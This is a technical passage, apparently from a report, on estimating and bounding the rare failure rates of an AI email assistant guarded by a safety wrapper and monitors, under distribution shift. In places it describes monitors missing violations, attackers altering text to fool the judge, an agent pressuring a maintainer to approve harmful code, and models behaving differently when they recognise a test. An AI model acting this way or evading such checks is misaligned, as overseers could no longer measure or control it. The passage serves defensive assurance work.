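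The second test concerned attacks meant to make a language model break its safety policy. Wang and colleagues assumed that a small share of users, such as one in 1,000, are attackers, and that everyone else contributes almost no violations. They estimated the overall violation rate by multiplying that share by the attackers' success rate (between 5% and 25%). The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28% in either direction.

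The combined rate in this test is low only because of the assumed share of attackers. The firm can estimate the attack success rate by plain sampling and multiply it by that share. Reaching a 10% relative standard error takes 1,900 attacks if 5% succeed and 300 if 25% succeed, so this test doesn't show that the firm needs a rare-event method for such a rate.

SCARCE also needs labelled data from the population of interest. For language models, it estimates the probability of a high score and then corrects it:

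P(violation) = P(high score) × precision / recall.

Precision is the share of high-scoring outputs that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that score high. When Wang and colleagues switched to another kind of attack, the error was about 42% with the old correction and 2.9% with new labelled data.

### The number of runs before a failure

The firm can ask how many times the assistant can repeat a task before it fails, instead of estimating a tiny probability. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) defines this quantity as the number of generations a model needs to produce an unsafe response to a given prompt, and uses conformal calibration to compute a lower bound on it.

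In a simple version, the firm would run each of 99 tasks until it failed or had run 1,000 times, then sort the tasks by the run on which they first failed. If the tenth-earliest failure came on run 240, a new exchangeable task will last until at least run 240 with probability 90%. If fewer than ten tasks failed, the firm can only conclude that a new task will get through 1,000 runs with probability 90%. Davidov and colleagues use survival analysis, which was developed for data like this, such as medical studies that end while some patients are still alive. Their method computes a separate bound for each prompt and uses the sampling budget more efficiently.

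Such a bound limits the failure rate less than it may seem to. Suppose 10% of tasks fail on every run and the other 90% never fail. A new task then has a 90% chance of never failing, however many times it is run, but the failure rate is 10%.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

All the methods so far estimate the failure rate from failures that appear in some form in the simulation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, extrapolates instead. According to Liu and colleagues, it estimates the risk separately for many prompts, then uses the highest observed risks to predict how extreme the risks will become as a deployment handles more prompts.

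Suppose the firm has estimated the risk for 10,000 tasks and found that it is above 0.01% for 100 of them, above 0.1% for ten and above 1% for one. The number of tasks above the threshold falls tenfold each time the threshold rises tenfold. If this pattern continues, one task in 100,000 has a risk above 10%, and at 1,000 episodes a day the firm will meet such a task about every 100 days.

The forecast holds only if the pattern continues. An attacker might write an email that works every time, and the risks of the 10,000 ordinary tasks would not predict this. The forecast also needs each task's risk as input, and plain sampling takes about a million runs per task to estimate a risk of 0.01% to within 10%. Importance sampling could reduce that number, so the two approaches can complement each other.

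### What each estimate describes and what it can bound

Several of these methods give the rate for a single prompt, but the firm's failure rate is an average over all its tasks. A few dangerous tasks can account for most of that average. If one task in 10,000 contains an attack that succeeds 10% of the time, the overall rate is at least one in 100,000, even if the rate on a typical task is one in a billion. To estimate the overall rate, the simulator has to draw the task as its first random step. The estimate then applies to the simulated tasks, which may differ from real ones.

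The methods also give different guarantees. An asymptotic interval is guaranteed to reach its stated confidence only as the number of runs approaches infinity, and may fall short with any finite number.

| Method | What the result describes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative unalignment | One prompt | Unbiased, with no finite-sample upper limit |
| Weighted ensemble | One prompt | Unbiased, with an asymptotic interval |
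| Importance splitting on a formal model | The model | Usually an asymptotic interval |
| SCARCE | An assumed mix of users | Finite-sample limit on overestimates |
| Time to the first unsafe response | A new prompt like those used for calibration | Finite-sample lower bound on the number of generations |
| Tail extrapolation | Prompts in a larger deployment | Depends on the shape of the fitted tail |

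Wang and colleagues use Ville's inequality to show that, with probability at least 95%, SCARCE's estimate never exceeds 20 times the true probability, assuming that the estimate at each level isn't too high on average. This doesn't establish that the reported probability is a valid upper bound, although an appendix describes it as one. An estimate of zero would satisfy the inequality whatever the true rate is.

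The inequality gives a lower bound on the failure rate. If the estimate is one in 10,000, the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least one in 200,000. By Markov's inequality, any unbiased, nonnegative estimate gives the same bound at a fixed sample size. So without further assumptions, a rare-event simulation can show that the assistant is too dangerous but not that it is safe enough.

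To put an upper limit on the failure rate, the firm needs a proof that no failed episode can have a weight above some number W. The failure rate is then at most W times the probability of failure under the proposal, which the firm can bound with the Clopper–Pearson interval. In the first example, the reply to a stranger was the only possible failure, and W was 0.000004. If 75 of 300 simulated episodes fail, the upper limit under the proposal is 29.5%, so the true rate is below 1.18 in a million at 95% confidence. The proof has to cover every possible failure, including those nobody has thought of. That may be possible for a small formal model, but nobody has such a proof for a language model that can use a mailbox.

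### Running the wrapper inside the simulator

The three language-model studies measured text outputs, without tools or a wrapper. To estimate its own agent's failure rate, the firm would have to simulate the agent, wrapper and tools together, so that the agent can react each time the wrapper refuses an action.

In importance sampling, the weight must account for every random choice whose probability the proposal changes. If the firm modifies only the agent, the probabilities of the incoming emails and the judge's answers cancel out. The weight is then the product of the probability ratios for every token the agent wrote. The firm needs the token probabilities from both versions of the agent, and the provider of a closed model may not supply them.

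Long episodes make the weights unstable. Suppose the ratio for each token varies independently by about 5% among failed episodes. After 50 tokens, the longest outputs that Yang and colleagues tested, the effective sample size is about 88% of the number of failures. After 2,000 tokens, or 100 for each of the assistant's 20 calls, it falls to about 0.7%.

Splitting avoids these weights but requires the firm to save and restore everything that affects the rest of the episode, including the conversation, the mailbox, the accounts and any running totals in the wrapper. Zhao and colleagues reran episodes from saved sandbox states. The copies also need some randomness after the restart, because all copies of a state will behave identically if the agent always picks the most probable token and the environment is deterministic.

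The firm needs an importance function other than the judge's score, such as whether a guest's data is already in a draft to a stranger. The wrapper already computes the judge's score, but the failures that matter are violations that score low enough for the wrapper to allow. Copying the runs with the highest scores would mostly produce calls that the wrapper blocks.

The program that checks finished episodes also has to be far more accurate than in an ordinary test. If it wrongly flags one clean episode in 10,000 and the true failure rate is one in a million, about 99% of the episodes flagged in ordinary runs would be false alarms. A rare-event method would then concentrate its runs on episodes that the checker wrongly flags, and would give a precise estimate of the false-alarm rate rather than the failure rate.

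## Predicting violations from a learned Markov chain

A test that counts failures records only whether each episode failed. The firm can also use the steps within each episode to learn a simple model of how episodes unfold, and compute from it how likely a violation is at any point. The usual choice is a Markov chain, which has a finite set of states and a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other state. The next state depends only on the current one, not on how the episode got there.

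Every mailbox and conversation is different, so real episodes have no short list of states. The firm has to replace the details with a few symbols, such as "the draft contains personal data". This step is called abstraction, and most of the method's weaknesses come from it.

### A chain with four states

Suppose the firm sorts every moment of 280 logged episodes into four states: ordinary work, a draft with personal data in it, a violation, and a clean end. It then counts the transitions.

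| From | To ordinary work | To a draft with personal data | To a violation | To a clean end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 1,600 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Draft with personal data | 120 | 0 | 14 | 66 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the transition probabilities. Let w be the probability of an eventual violation from ordinary work, and d the same probability from a draft with personal data. Then

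w = 0.8w + 0.1d
d = 0.6w + 0.07.

The first equation gives w = d/2. Substituting this into the second gives d = 10%, so w = 5%.

Plain counting also gives a failure rate of 5%, since 14 of the 280 episodes ended in a violation. With complete episodes and unadjusted counts, the two methods always give the same figure, even if the assistant doesn't behave like a Markov chain. *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (Bazille, Genest and colleagues, 2020) likewise shows that learning a chain for one such property takes as many runs as estimating its probability directly.

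The chain adds the 10% figure, which a monitor can use to recognize that the risk has doubled once personal data is in a draft. It can also combine transitions from different episodes. If a violation takes three transitions in a row, each with a probability of 1%, the chain gives a rate of one in a million for that path, even if no logged episode contains all three. But this figure relies on the assumption that each transition depends only on the current state.

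### How ProbGuard uses the chain

*Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025), renamed ProbGuard in the 2026 version, turns this method into a wrapper. The wrapper takes its symbols from the safety rule. One rule forbids a household robot from staying out of the kitchen beyond a set time while the stove is on. This rule has three yes-or-no conditions (the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen, the time is up), so the chain has at most eight states.

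Wang and Sun run the agent repeatedly and count the transitions. They add 1 to the count of every transition that is physically possible, so that a rare one missing from the data doesn't get a probability of zero. If the agent left state i a total of n times, x of them to state j, and k next states are possible, the estimate is

(x + 1)/(n + k).

For a state with 30 visits, three possible next states and no observed violations, the estimated probability of a violation at the next step is 1/33, or about 3%.

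While the agent runs, the monitor looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe, given its current state, and intervenes if this is below a threshold θ. It can halt the agent, alert a person, or add a warning to the agent's prompt. In one example, the robot plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Its probability of staying safe is 0.86, so a threshold of 0.9 triggers a warning. The first version set the threshold on the risk instead, so a threshold of 0.1 there corresponds to θ = 0.9 in the latest version.

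The household tests used GPT-4o-mini as the agent and a separate chain for each task, learned from 30 runs.

| Monitor | Unsafe episodes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halts, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halts, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halts, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halts, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The first version reported that the strictest setting enforces safety on 93.6% of unsafe tasks, which is the relative drop from 40.6% to 2.6%. But more than half of the episodes this monitor halted would probably have finished safely. Warning the agent did better on both measures than halting at θ = 0.5. These figures apply to tasks the agent had already run 30 times, and the firm won't have a chain for each new request.

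Wang and Sun also tested ProbGuard on a simulated self-driving car, which doesn't use a language model. They measured how long before a collision or traffic violation the monitor gave its first warning in seven scenarios, and how often it gave false alarms on safe drives.

| θ | False alarms | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 0.01 s | 6.2 s | 15.8 s |
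| 0.5 | 75% | 0.01 s | 9.3 s | 23.0 s |
| 0.7 | 100% | 0.77 s | 15.8 s | 38.7 s |

The first version's main result was that ProbGuard predicted every violation, 0.77 to 38.66 seconds ahead. In the latest version, those times are for θ = 0.7, where the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms and still warned before every violation, but in one scenario the warning came 0.01 seconds ahead, which would have been useless because a single check takes about 0.1 seconds.

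### The error bound

ProbGuard's statistical guarantee is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound from Bazille and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sampled runs, the estimated probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one.

The main difficulty is that small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can produce a large error in the computed risk. Suppose that at each step, the assistant has a 0.1% chance of sending a permitted email, a 0.1% chance of sending a forbidden one, and otherwise waits. The two emails are equally likely to come first, so the risk of the forbidden one coming first is 50%. If the firm estimates the two chances as 0.19% and 0.01%, each estimate is off by only 0.09 percentage points, but the computed risk is 5%.

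The bound therefore includes a factor for how much a chain magnifies such errors, and the number of times each state must be visited grows with the square of this factor. In Wang and Sun's household chains, the factor ranged from 1 to 481. Wang and Sun would have needed between 530 and about 100,000 runs to keep the error to at most ten percentage points at 95% confidence.

The simulated car stays in the same state for more than 99.9% of steps, which raises the factor to between 10 million and 100 million and makes the bound impractical. Wang and Sun drop the added counts for the car and use a weaker bound that covers only the monitored safety property. The weaker bound requires 185 to 1,016 runs. Okamoto's bound also gives 185 runs for estimating one probability directly with the same precision.

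Every chain in the experiments came from 30 runs, which is too few for the formal guarantee. Wang and Sun acknowledge this and present the results as evidence that the monitor is useful in practice. Even a chain with enough runs for this precision could give a risk estimate of 5% when the true risk is 15%.

### Learning during deployment

ProbGuard's chains stay fixed once the monitor is running. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes a design that keeps learning while it runs. It uses a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choice of action from the random result of that action. One component records each tool call as a state, an action and a next state, and another updates the transition frequencies. A model checker periodically recomputes the probabilities the developer has asked for, and the system can alert a person if one crosses a limit. The developer has to define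 the states by hand.

The evidence so far is a proof of concept on RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs using 14 tools. In the example, the learned model gives a 75% chance that the agent searches the code after forming a hypothesis and a 25% chance that it looks for similar function calls. Koohestani does not report violation rates, false alarms, warning times or an error bound.

For a Markov decision process, the checker computes the highest probability of an outcome under any choice of actions, which can be far above the agent's actual rate. Suppose the assistant picks a risky tool 1% of the time, and half of those calls are violations. The actual rate is 0.5% per choice, but the computed maximum is 50%. Koohestani uses the maximum probability of success to predict whether RepairAgent will fix a bug, which is too optimistic if the agent doesn't always make the best choice.

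Learning can also be slow if old and new data count equally. If a transition occurred on 1% of 10,000 visits and its probability then jumps to 10%, the estimate after another 1,000 visits is only 1.8%.

### When two histories share a state

Bazille and colleagues assume that the real system is a Markov chain with known states. The firm's four-state chain may not satisfy this assumption. Suppose that 180 of the 200 drafts with personal data answered a request from the guest concerned and 20 answered a stranger. Suppose also that all 14 violations came from those 20 drafts, and the other six ended cleanly.

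After a stranger's request, the risk of a violation is 70%. After a guest's request it is 3.3%, because the assistant may return to ordinary work and hear from a stranger later. The four-state chain merges the two histories, so it gives the weighted average of the two risks, 10%, in both cases.

If the firm halts the assistant when the estimated risk exceeds 20%, the monitor never intervenes and all 14 violations occur. More data would make the firm more confident in the wrong number. After a million episodes, the estimate would be very close to 10%, with a tiny margin of error, but the risk after a stranger's request would still be 70%. Comparing the chain's overall failure rate with the actual one wouldn't reveal the problem either, because both are 5%.

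If the firm added "a stranger asked" to the symbols, the monitor would halt the 20 strangers' drafts and prevent all 14 violations. But the firm can only add distinctions it has thought of, and each yes-or-no condition can double the number of states. Ten conditions allow 1,024 states, many of which would have few visits or none. For a state with no visits and three possible next states, the formula with added counts gives each a probability of one third, regardless of what the assistant would do. And if the symbols don't describe a certain kind of violation, such as a leak in a forwarded thread, the chain leaves it out.

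Wang and Sun note that their guarantee doesn't cover errors from an inadequate abstraction. It also doesn't cover what the agent does after a warning. The chain describes how the agent behaves without warnings, so it could not have predicted the 14.1% of unsafe episodes with warnings.

Conformal calibration works for any score, so the firm can still use the chain's estimated risk as the score and set the threshold on fresh episodes.

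### Combining guarantees from several layers

The chain's error bound holds only if the abstraction is adequate. Systems with several safeguards often have conditional guarantees like this, where one safeguard works only if another has worked. Bensalem and colleagues propose three layers for such systems. One checks the agent's plan against the user's request and the policy, one checks that the current situation suits the plan, and one supervises the execution. The system counts as safe only if all three succeed, whereas when two judges check the same email, either can catch what the other misses.

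Suppose the plan is acceptable in 99% of episodes, the situation is suitable in 99% of those, and the execution is safe in 99% of the episodes where both hold. The system is then safe in 0.99³, or about 97.0%, of episodes. This calculation doesn't require independence, because each percentage refers only to the episodes that passed the earlier layers.

If the firm knows only that each of the three layers succeeds in 99% of all episodes, it can't multiply those rates, but it can use the union bound. Each layer fails in 1% of episodes, so no more than 3% of episodes include a failure, and the system is safe in at least 97%. The true figure is 97% if no two layers ever fail in the same episode and 99% if all three always fail together.

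The union bound and the product of the conditional success rates can differ more when the layers are weaker. Bensalem and colleagues use the illustrative example of a care robot whose layers succeed in 95%, 90% and 92% of all cases, for which the union bound gives 77%. If the first layer removes many of the plans that would cause trouble later, the conditional rates for the other two might be 94% and 96%, and the product of the three rates is then 85.7%. Strong layers can't make up for a weak one. If the 90% layer drops to 75%, the union bound falls to 62%, and raising the other two layers to 99% only brings it up to 73%.

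Bensalem and colleagues also give a bound that adds the probability of each pair of layers failing together to the union bound's result. This bound can exceed the true probability of safety. If all three layers fail together in 1% of episodes and never fail otherwise, the system is safe in 99% of episodes, but the formula gives 97% + 3 × 1%, or 100%. Adding the joint failure probabilities of only two of the three pairs gives a valid bound, which is 99% in this case.

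Estimating the percentages is harder. The steps within an episode aren't independent, so the firm has to record one result per layer for each episode, and the uncertainty in the three estimates still adds up. If the layers share a language model, they may tend to fail together. The union bound is then still valid, but it may be too cautious to be useful. Bensalem and colleagues add that all the estimates must be redone when the model changes and checked again if the environment drifts. They call their bounds "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates".

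## When deployment differs from the test data

Every bound so far applies to new episodes only if they come from the same distribution as the test or calibration data. Even a careful attempt to repeat a test can change that distribution. Researchers once rebuilt the test sets of the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedure. Existing models made 50% to 100% more errors on the new images (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020, *Robust Validation*). The firm's assistant is likely to face bigger changes.

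### How exchangeability breaks

The easiest change to notice is a new kind of task or tool. If the owner connects the assistant to a calendar, the log will contain tool names that weren't in the test data. Familiar tasks can also change. *Green SARC* (2026) calibrated cost forecasts for AI agents on short conversations and applied them to long ones. A limit meant to cover 90% of cases covered 98.8%, so a gate that used it would have rejected work needlessly. Coverage can also fall below the target. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, point out that without further assumptions nobody can tell in advance whether coverage will be too high or too low.

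A change in the scores can reveal such a shift. In a COVID-19 case study, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compared scores using the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which runs from 0 to 1. On the tasks where conformal prediction failed worst, the gap was 0.68 to 0.96. The firm can compare its judge's scores from the test and from deployment without labelling any calls, but this is a weak check on violations. If 2% of calls are violations, even a complete change in their scores adds at most 0.02 to the gap. The firm would need roughly 9,000 calls from each period to distinguish a gap that small from chance.

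A model update can change the assistant's behaviour even if the emails stay the same. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) forecasts evaluation scores for AI agents, and the coverage of its fixed intervals fell after one agent had a new release. Providers don't always announce updates, so the firm can rerun a fixed set of tasks every week and watch for changes in the number of calls or blocks.

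Changing the wrapper has a similar effect, because blocks influence what the agent proposes next. After the change, the agent may retry more often when blocked, or retry differently. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in control systems, where updating the safety margins can change the distribution of the scores and invalidate the guarantee.

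Failures can also be correlated across users. Suppose that on one day in 100, an attacker sends everyone the same email and every episode fails, while no episodes fail on other days. The failure rate over the year is 1%, but a test using tasks from one ordinary week would find no failures. Sampling from the whole year's log helps, although the log contains only three or four attack days. Clustered failures are a sign of this problem. If 1,000 episodes a day failed independently at a 1% rate, most days would have between 4 and 16 failures, rather than 0 or 1,000.

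A sandbox can lack something that a failure requires. In AISI's July 2026 test, an agent on the live internet pressed a real software maintainer to approve harmful code. A sandbox without a maintainer could not have produced that failure. The firm can run harmless tasks in both the sandbox and deployment and compare the calls, tool errors and blocks, but this won't reveal differences that matter only in harmful episodes.

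Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, perhaps from invented company names or round invoice amounts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) treats the possibility of such behaviour as established, citing earlier work that includes studies of evaluation awareness. Small cues can change behaviour even without deception. For example, the coding agent Zhao and colleagues tested gave up more often than predicted when its prompt mentioned the gate.

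Suppose the assistant recognises 90% of test episodes as tests and never fails in them, but fails in 10% of the others. Its failure rate in testing is 1%, but its failure rate in deployment is 10% if it never mistakes real work for a test. The firm can make its test tasks more realistic and see whether failures become more common. It can also search the assistant's written reasoning for mentions of a test, but the assistant may recognise a test without mentioning it.

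### Two inequalities

Let P be the distribution of episodes in the test and Q the distribution in deployment. The total variation distance d between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. "The episode contains a violation" is one such event, so

failure rate in deployment ≤ failure rate in the test + d.

The density ratio of an episode is its probability under Q divided by its probability under P. If this ratio is at most M for every possible episode, each failing episode is at most M times as likely in deployment, so

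failure rate in deployment ≤ M × failure rate in the test.

Suppose the firm has a tested bound of 0.01%. If the distance is 0.01, the failure rate in deployment could be as high as 1.01%, about 100 times the tested bound. This is because one deployment episode in 100 could be of a kind absent from the test, and all of those episodes could fail. If the density ratio is at most 2, the failure rate could be no higher than 0.02%.

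Both inequalities carry over to conformal guarantees. For a target error rate α, *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that the error rate after a shift is at most α + d on average, and gives a high-probability version with the same added d.

The same change can look large by one measure and small by the other. Suppose the test had 90% invoices and 10% bookings, deployment has 80% and 20%, and the episodes within each type are unchanged. The distance is 0.1 and the largest density ratio is 2. If the tested bound is 0.01%, the first inequality gives a bound of 10.01% for deployment and the second gives 0.02%. If instead 1% of deployment episodes are job applications, which the test didn't include, the distance is only 0.01 but the density ratio is infinite, so only the first inequality gives a bound.

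Extra kinds of tasks in the test weaken the bound much less than missing ones. If 1% of test episodes are of a kind that never occurs in deployment, and the rest match deployment, the density ratio is at most 1/0.99, so the bound rises from 0.01% to 0.0101%. Barber and colleagues prove a similar result for conformal prediction with independent data. If a fraction ε of the calibration data comes from arbitrary other distributions, the limit on the error rate rises only from α to α/(1 − ε). So when the firm isn't sure whether a kind of task will occur, it should include some tasks of that kind in the test.

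For rare failures, the distance has to be smaller than the rate the firm wants to claim. To claim 0.02% from a tested bound of 0.01%, the firm needs a distance of at most 0.0001, so at most one deployment episode in 10,000 can be of an unfamiliar kind. By the zero-failure formula, showing this for a single recognisable kind, such as job applications, takes 29,956 deployment episodes with none of that kind. Testing the 0.02% claim directly in deployment would take about half as many episodes, 14,978 without a failure.

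### What data can show about a shift

Data can show that a shift is large. Auto mode missed 17% of violations in Anthropic's test and 81% in the test by Ji and colleagues. If these figures were exact and both tests used the same wrapper, the distance between the two sets of violations would be at least 0.64 by the first inequality, and the largest density ratio would be at least 4.8 by the second.

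Showing that a shift is small is much harder. Suppose the test draws from a trillion equally likely emails, and deployment draws from a random half of them. The total variation distance is 0.5, but if the firm took 10,000 emails from each, it would almost certainly see no email twice and couldn't detect the difference. To rule out such a shift, the firm has to assume something about how the distributions can differ, for example that only the mix of task types changes.

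A few summary features can't establish how far the deployment data are from the test data either. *C-GRPO* (2026) calibrated a language model on school mathematics questions and tested it on other question sets. It estimated the distance between the sets from how often the model solved the questions, how much its answers varied in length, and how many words the questions shared. Coverage stayed above the theoretical limit even on a set of very difficult science questions, which is good evidence about those data sets. But the distance between summary features can never exceed the distance between the full distributions and may be much smaller, so a limit based on such an estimate can be too optimistic.

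### Weighting the calibration data

If the firm knows how the distribution has changed, it can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble deployment. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, do this for cases where the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for a given input does not. They weight each calibration case by its density ratio, which is the probability density of its input in deployment divided by the density of that input in the calibration data.

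For the wrapper, the calibration rule becomes

(total weight of missed violations + w) / (total weight of all labelled violations + w) ≤ α,

where w is the weight of the new call. With all weights equal to 1, this is the earlier rule, (m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Suppose the firm has 100 labelled violations, 90 from invoices and 10 from bookings, but expects deployment violations to be split evenly between the two. An invoice violation has weight 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and a booking violation has weight 0.5/0.1 = 5. With a 5% target, the unweighted rule allows four misses among the 100. For a new booking, the weighted rule allows none, because the new call alone makes up 5/105, or 4.8%, of the total weight, and any miss would raise that share above 5%. For a new invoice, it allows up to eight missed invoice violations but no missed booking violations.

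Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size, here from 100 to about 36. The ten booking violations have half the total weight, so the threshold depends heavily on a few scores.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of cases when the test data had not shifted and 82.2% when it had. Weighting by the true density ratio raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between random splits because the effective sample size was smaller.

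The true density ratio is rarely known, but the firm can estimate it from unlabelled data by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier gives an input probability p of coming from deployment, the weight is p/(1 − p). In the wing experiment, estimated weights gave 91.0% coverage. For the wrapper, the firm can compare all calls instead of only violations, provided that each kind of call is as likely to be a violation in deployment as in calibration. The ratio for all calls then equals the ratio for violations times a constant, which cancels in the rule.

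The wing data had only five input variables, and one of the two classifiers, a logistic regression, had exactly the right form for the simulated shift. The other, a random forest, sometimes assigned a probability of 1 that an input came from deployment, which would have made that input's weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped the probabilities at 0.99. Weights are much harder to estimate for emails, because a classifier could separate this year's from last year's by a new product name, which would make the weights useless. If only the mix of task types has changed, the firm can use the ratios for the types instead, and a few hundred unlabelled episodes may be enough to estimate them.

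The firm needs labelled cases from deployment to check the assumption that the outcome for a given input is unchanged. Unlabelled data can't show this, because a model update can change the outcomes while the incoming emails stay the same.

### Fixed weights for an unknown shift

Barber and colleagues developed a method for shifts that nobody can describe exactly. The firm chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration case before it sees the data, for example by giving older cases less weight. The new case has weight 1. The coverage gap, which is the amount by which the error rate can exceed its target, is then at most

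Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Here dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole data sequence changes if case i and the new case are swapped. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of those two cases, because the swap affects two positions.

Suppose the firm has 1,000 labelled violations and their distribution drifts, so that the distance from the new case grows by 0.0001 with each step back in time. With equal weights, the coverage gap is at most 10%. If each violation instead gets 99% of the weight of the one after it, the gap is at most 2%, so a 5% target guarantees a miss rate of at most 7%. These weights add up to only about 99, so the firm can't use a target below 1%.

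Fixed weights adjust slowly to a sudden change. If a model update changed the distribution completely, the gap is at most 0.99^k after k new violations, a bound of 37% after 100 violations and 4.9% after 300. If the firm knows the date of the update, it should discard the older violations and calibrate on the new ones. For a 5% target, 19 new violations are enough. The weights are more useful when the change is gradual or has no known date.

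Barber and colleagues tried the method on 3,444 readings of electricity transfers between two Australian states. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of readings and the weighted version covered 89.0%. When they shuffled the readings, ordinary conformal prediction covered 89.9%, so the shortfall came from changes over time. The firm can run the same check on its own log by calibrating on earlier violations and testing on later ones, then repeating the process with the violations shuffled.

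If there is no shift, fixed weights keep the original guarantee and only reduce the effective sample size, whereas density-ratio weights can lose the guarantee if the estimated ratio is wrong. However, the size of the coverage gap depends on the distances dᵢ, which the firm can't observe. Barber and colleagues argue that a rough idea of the drift is usually enough to choose sensible weights, but they leave open whether data can show that the gap is small. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) builds on their bound, and its own bound depends on the same distances.

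### Calibrating for a range of distributions

The firm can also choose a threshold that works for every distribution within a given distance of the calibration data. Cauchois and colleagues measure this distance with an f-divergence, which is the average of f(density ratio) over the calibration distribution. With f(t) = ½(t − 1)², the divergence is half the average squared difference between the ratio and 1. If the divergence is at most ρ and the miss rate on the calibration distribution is a, the miss rate in deployment is at most

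a + √(2ρa(1 − a)).

The firm calibrates to a stricter target so that this expression stays within the limit it wants. If it limits the total variation distance d instead, *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives a correction that amounts to calibrating to α − d. This is impossible if d is α or more.

The earlier change from 90% invoices and 10% bookings to 80% and 20% has a divergence of 0.056. The table compares three ways to describe this change. The last two columns assume that the violations in the calibration set shift by the same amount.

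| Known limit on the shift | Bound from a tested rate of 0.01% | Calibration target for a 5% miss rate | Labelled violations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance of 0.1 | 10.01% | None, so the wrapper blocks everything | – |
| Divergence of 0.056 | 0.34% | 1.27% | 78 |
| Density ratio of 2 | 0.02% | 2.5% | 39 |

The firm would need only 19 violations without a shift. All three rows describe the same shift, so most of the increase above 19 comes from what the firm doesn't know about it.

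The guarantee holds only if the real shift is within the chosen radius. Cauchois and colleagues propose ways to estimate a plausible radius from data, but describe this part of their approach as "still heuristic". The firm could base the radius on how much its data changed from month to month last year, but next month's change may be larger. If the firm had enough labelled violations from deployment to measure the current shift reliably, it could calibrate on those violations directly.

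A single radius also doesn't distinguish between causes of shift. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) separates a change in the inputs from a change in the outcome for a given input, and shows that separating them is more efficient. For the firm, the first would be a different mix of emails and the second a different response to the same email. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) bounds the shift in whole trajectories. This suits an agent because a score computed from an episode can't shift more than the episodes themselves.

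### Separate guarantees for groups

If the firm expects only the mix of tasks to change, it can calibrate a separate threshold for each task type. This method, called Mondrian conformal prediction, gives each non-overlapping group its own guarantee. If the miss rate is at most 5% for invoices, bookings and complaints separately, it is at most 5% for any mix of the three.

The firm doesn't need to know the new mix, but it does need 19 labelled violations per group for a 5% target, or 99 per group for a 1% target. The same reasoning applies to complete episodes, so the earlier test, with 408 clean episodes for each of three task types, supports a failure rate below 1% for any mix of those types.

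Groups may overlap, as when a new customer complains about a booking. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) gives exact coverage for any finite list of groups named in advance, even if they overlap. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends this to groups that depend on the outcome as well as the input. These stronger guarantees can make prediction sets less useful. In the experiments in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), the 2023 method produced sets much larger than necessary.

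Splitting the data further eventually stops working. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that a method with guaranteed coverage for almost every individual input, whatever the distribution, must generally give intervals of infinite expected length. A wrapper with a guarantee for every individual email would similarly have to block nearly everything.

The firm can count the violations in each group, but it can't establish from old data that future violations within a group will resemble past ones. A new group has no calibration data, so the wrapper should block its calls or escalate them until the firm has labelled enough violations. Rahman and colleagues tested separate limits for argument roles, which held on unfamiliar tools, although their theorem didn't guarantee this.

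### Attackers

An attacker looks for inputs that the judge gets wrong, so past data can't put a limit on the shift. Ray analyses an attacker who can change the text the judge reads, up to a fixed budget such as a number of inserted tokens, without changing the action itself. Let η̄ be the largest increase in the miss rate that such an attacker can cause at any threshold. If the firm has calibrated on ordinary violations for an episode target of δ, with up to H proposals per episode, then

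failure rate ≤ δ + Hη̄.

The bound includes the factor H because the attacker can interfere with every proposal. With a 5% target, 20 proposals and an η̄ of 1%, the bound is 25%.

The firm can allow for the attacker in advance by calibrating to a miss rate of δ/H − η̄ instead of δ/H. This is possible only if η̄ is less than δ/H, which is 0.25% here. If η̄ is 0.1%, the target becomes 0.15%, and the firm needs at least 666 labelled violations instead of 399.

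Ray measured how one fixed change to the text affected 11 judges at one threshold. For eight of them, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points, more than chance would explain. Ray doesn't present these figures as estimates of η̄, because a different change or threshold could have a larger effect. The judges again saw only bare instructions. But if η̄ were 20% for the firm's judge, Hη̄ would be 400% and the bound would be useless. The actual failure rate could still be low, since the bound allows for a violation at every step.

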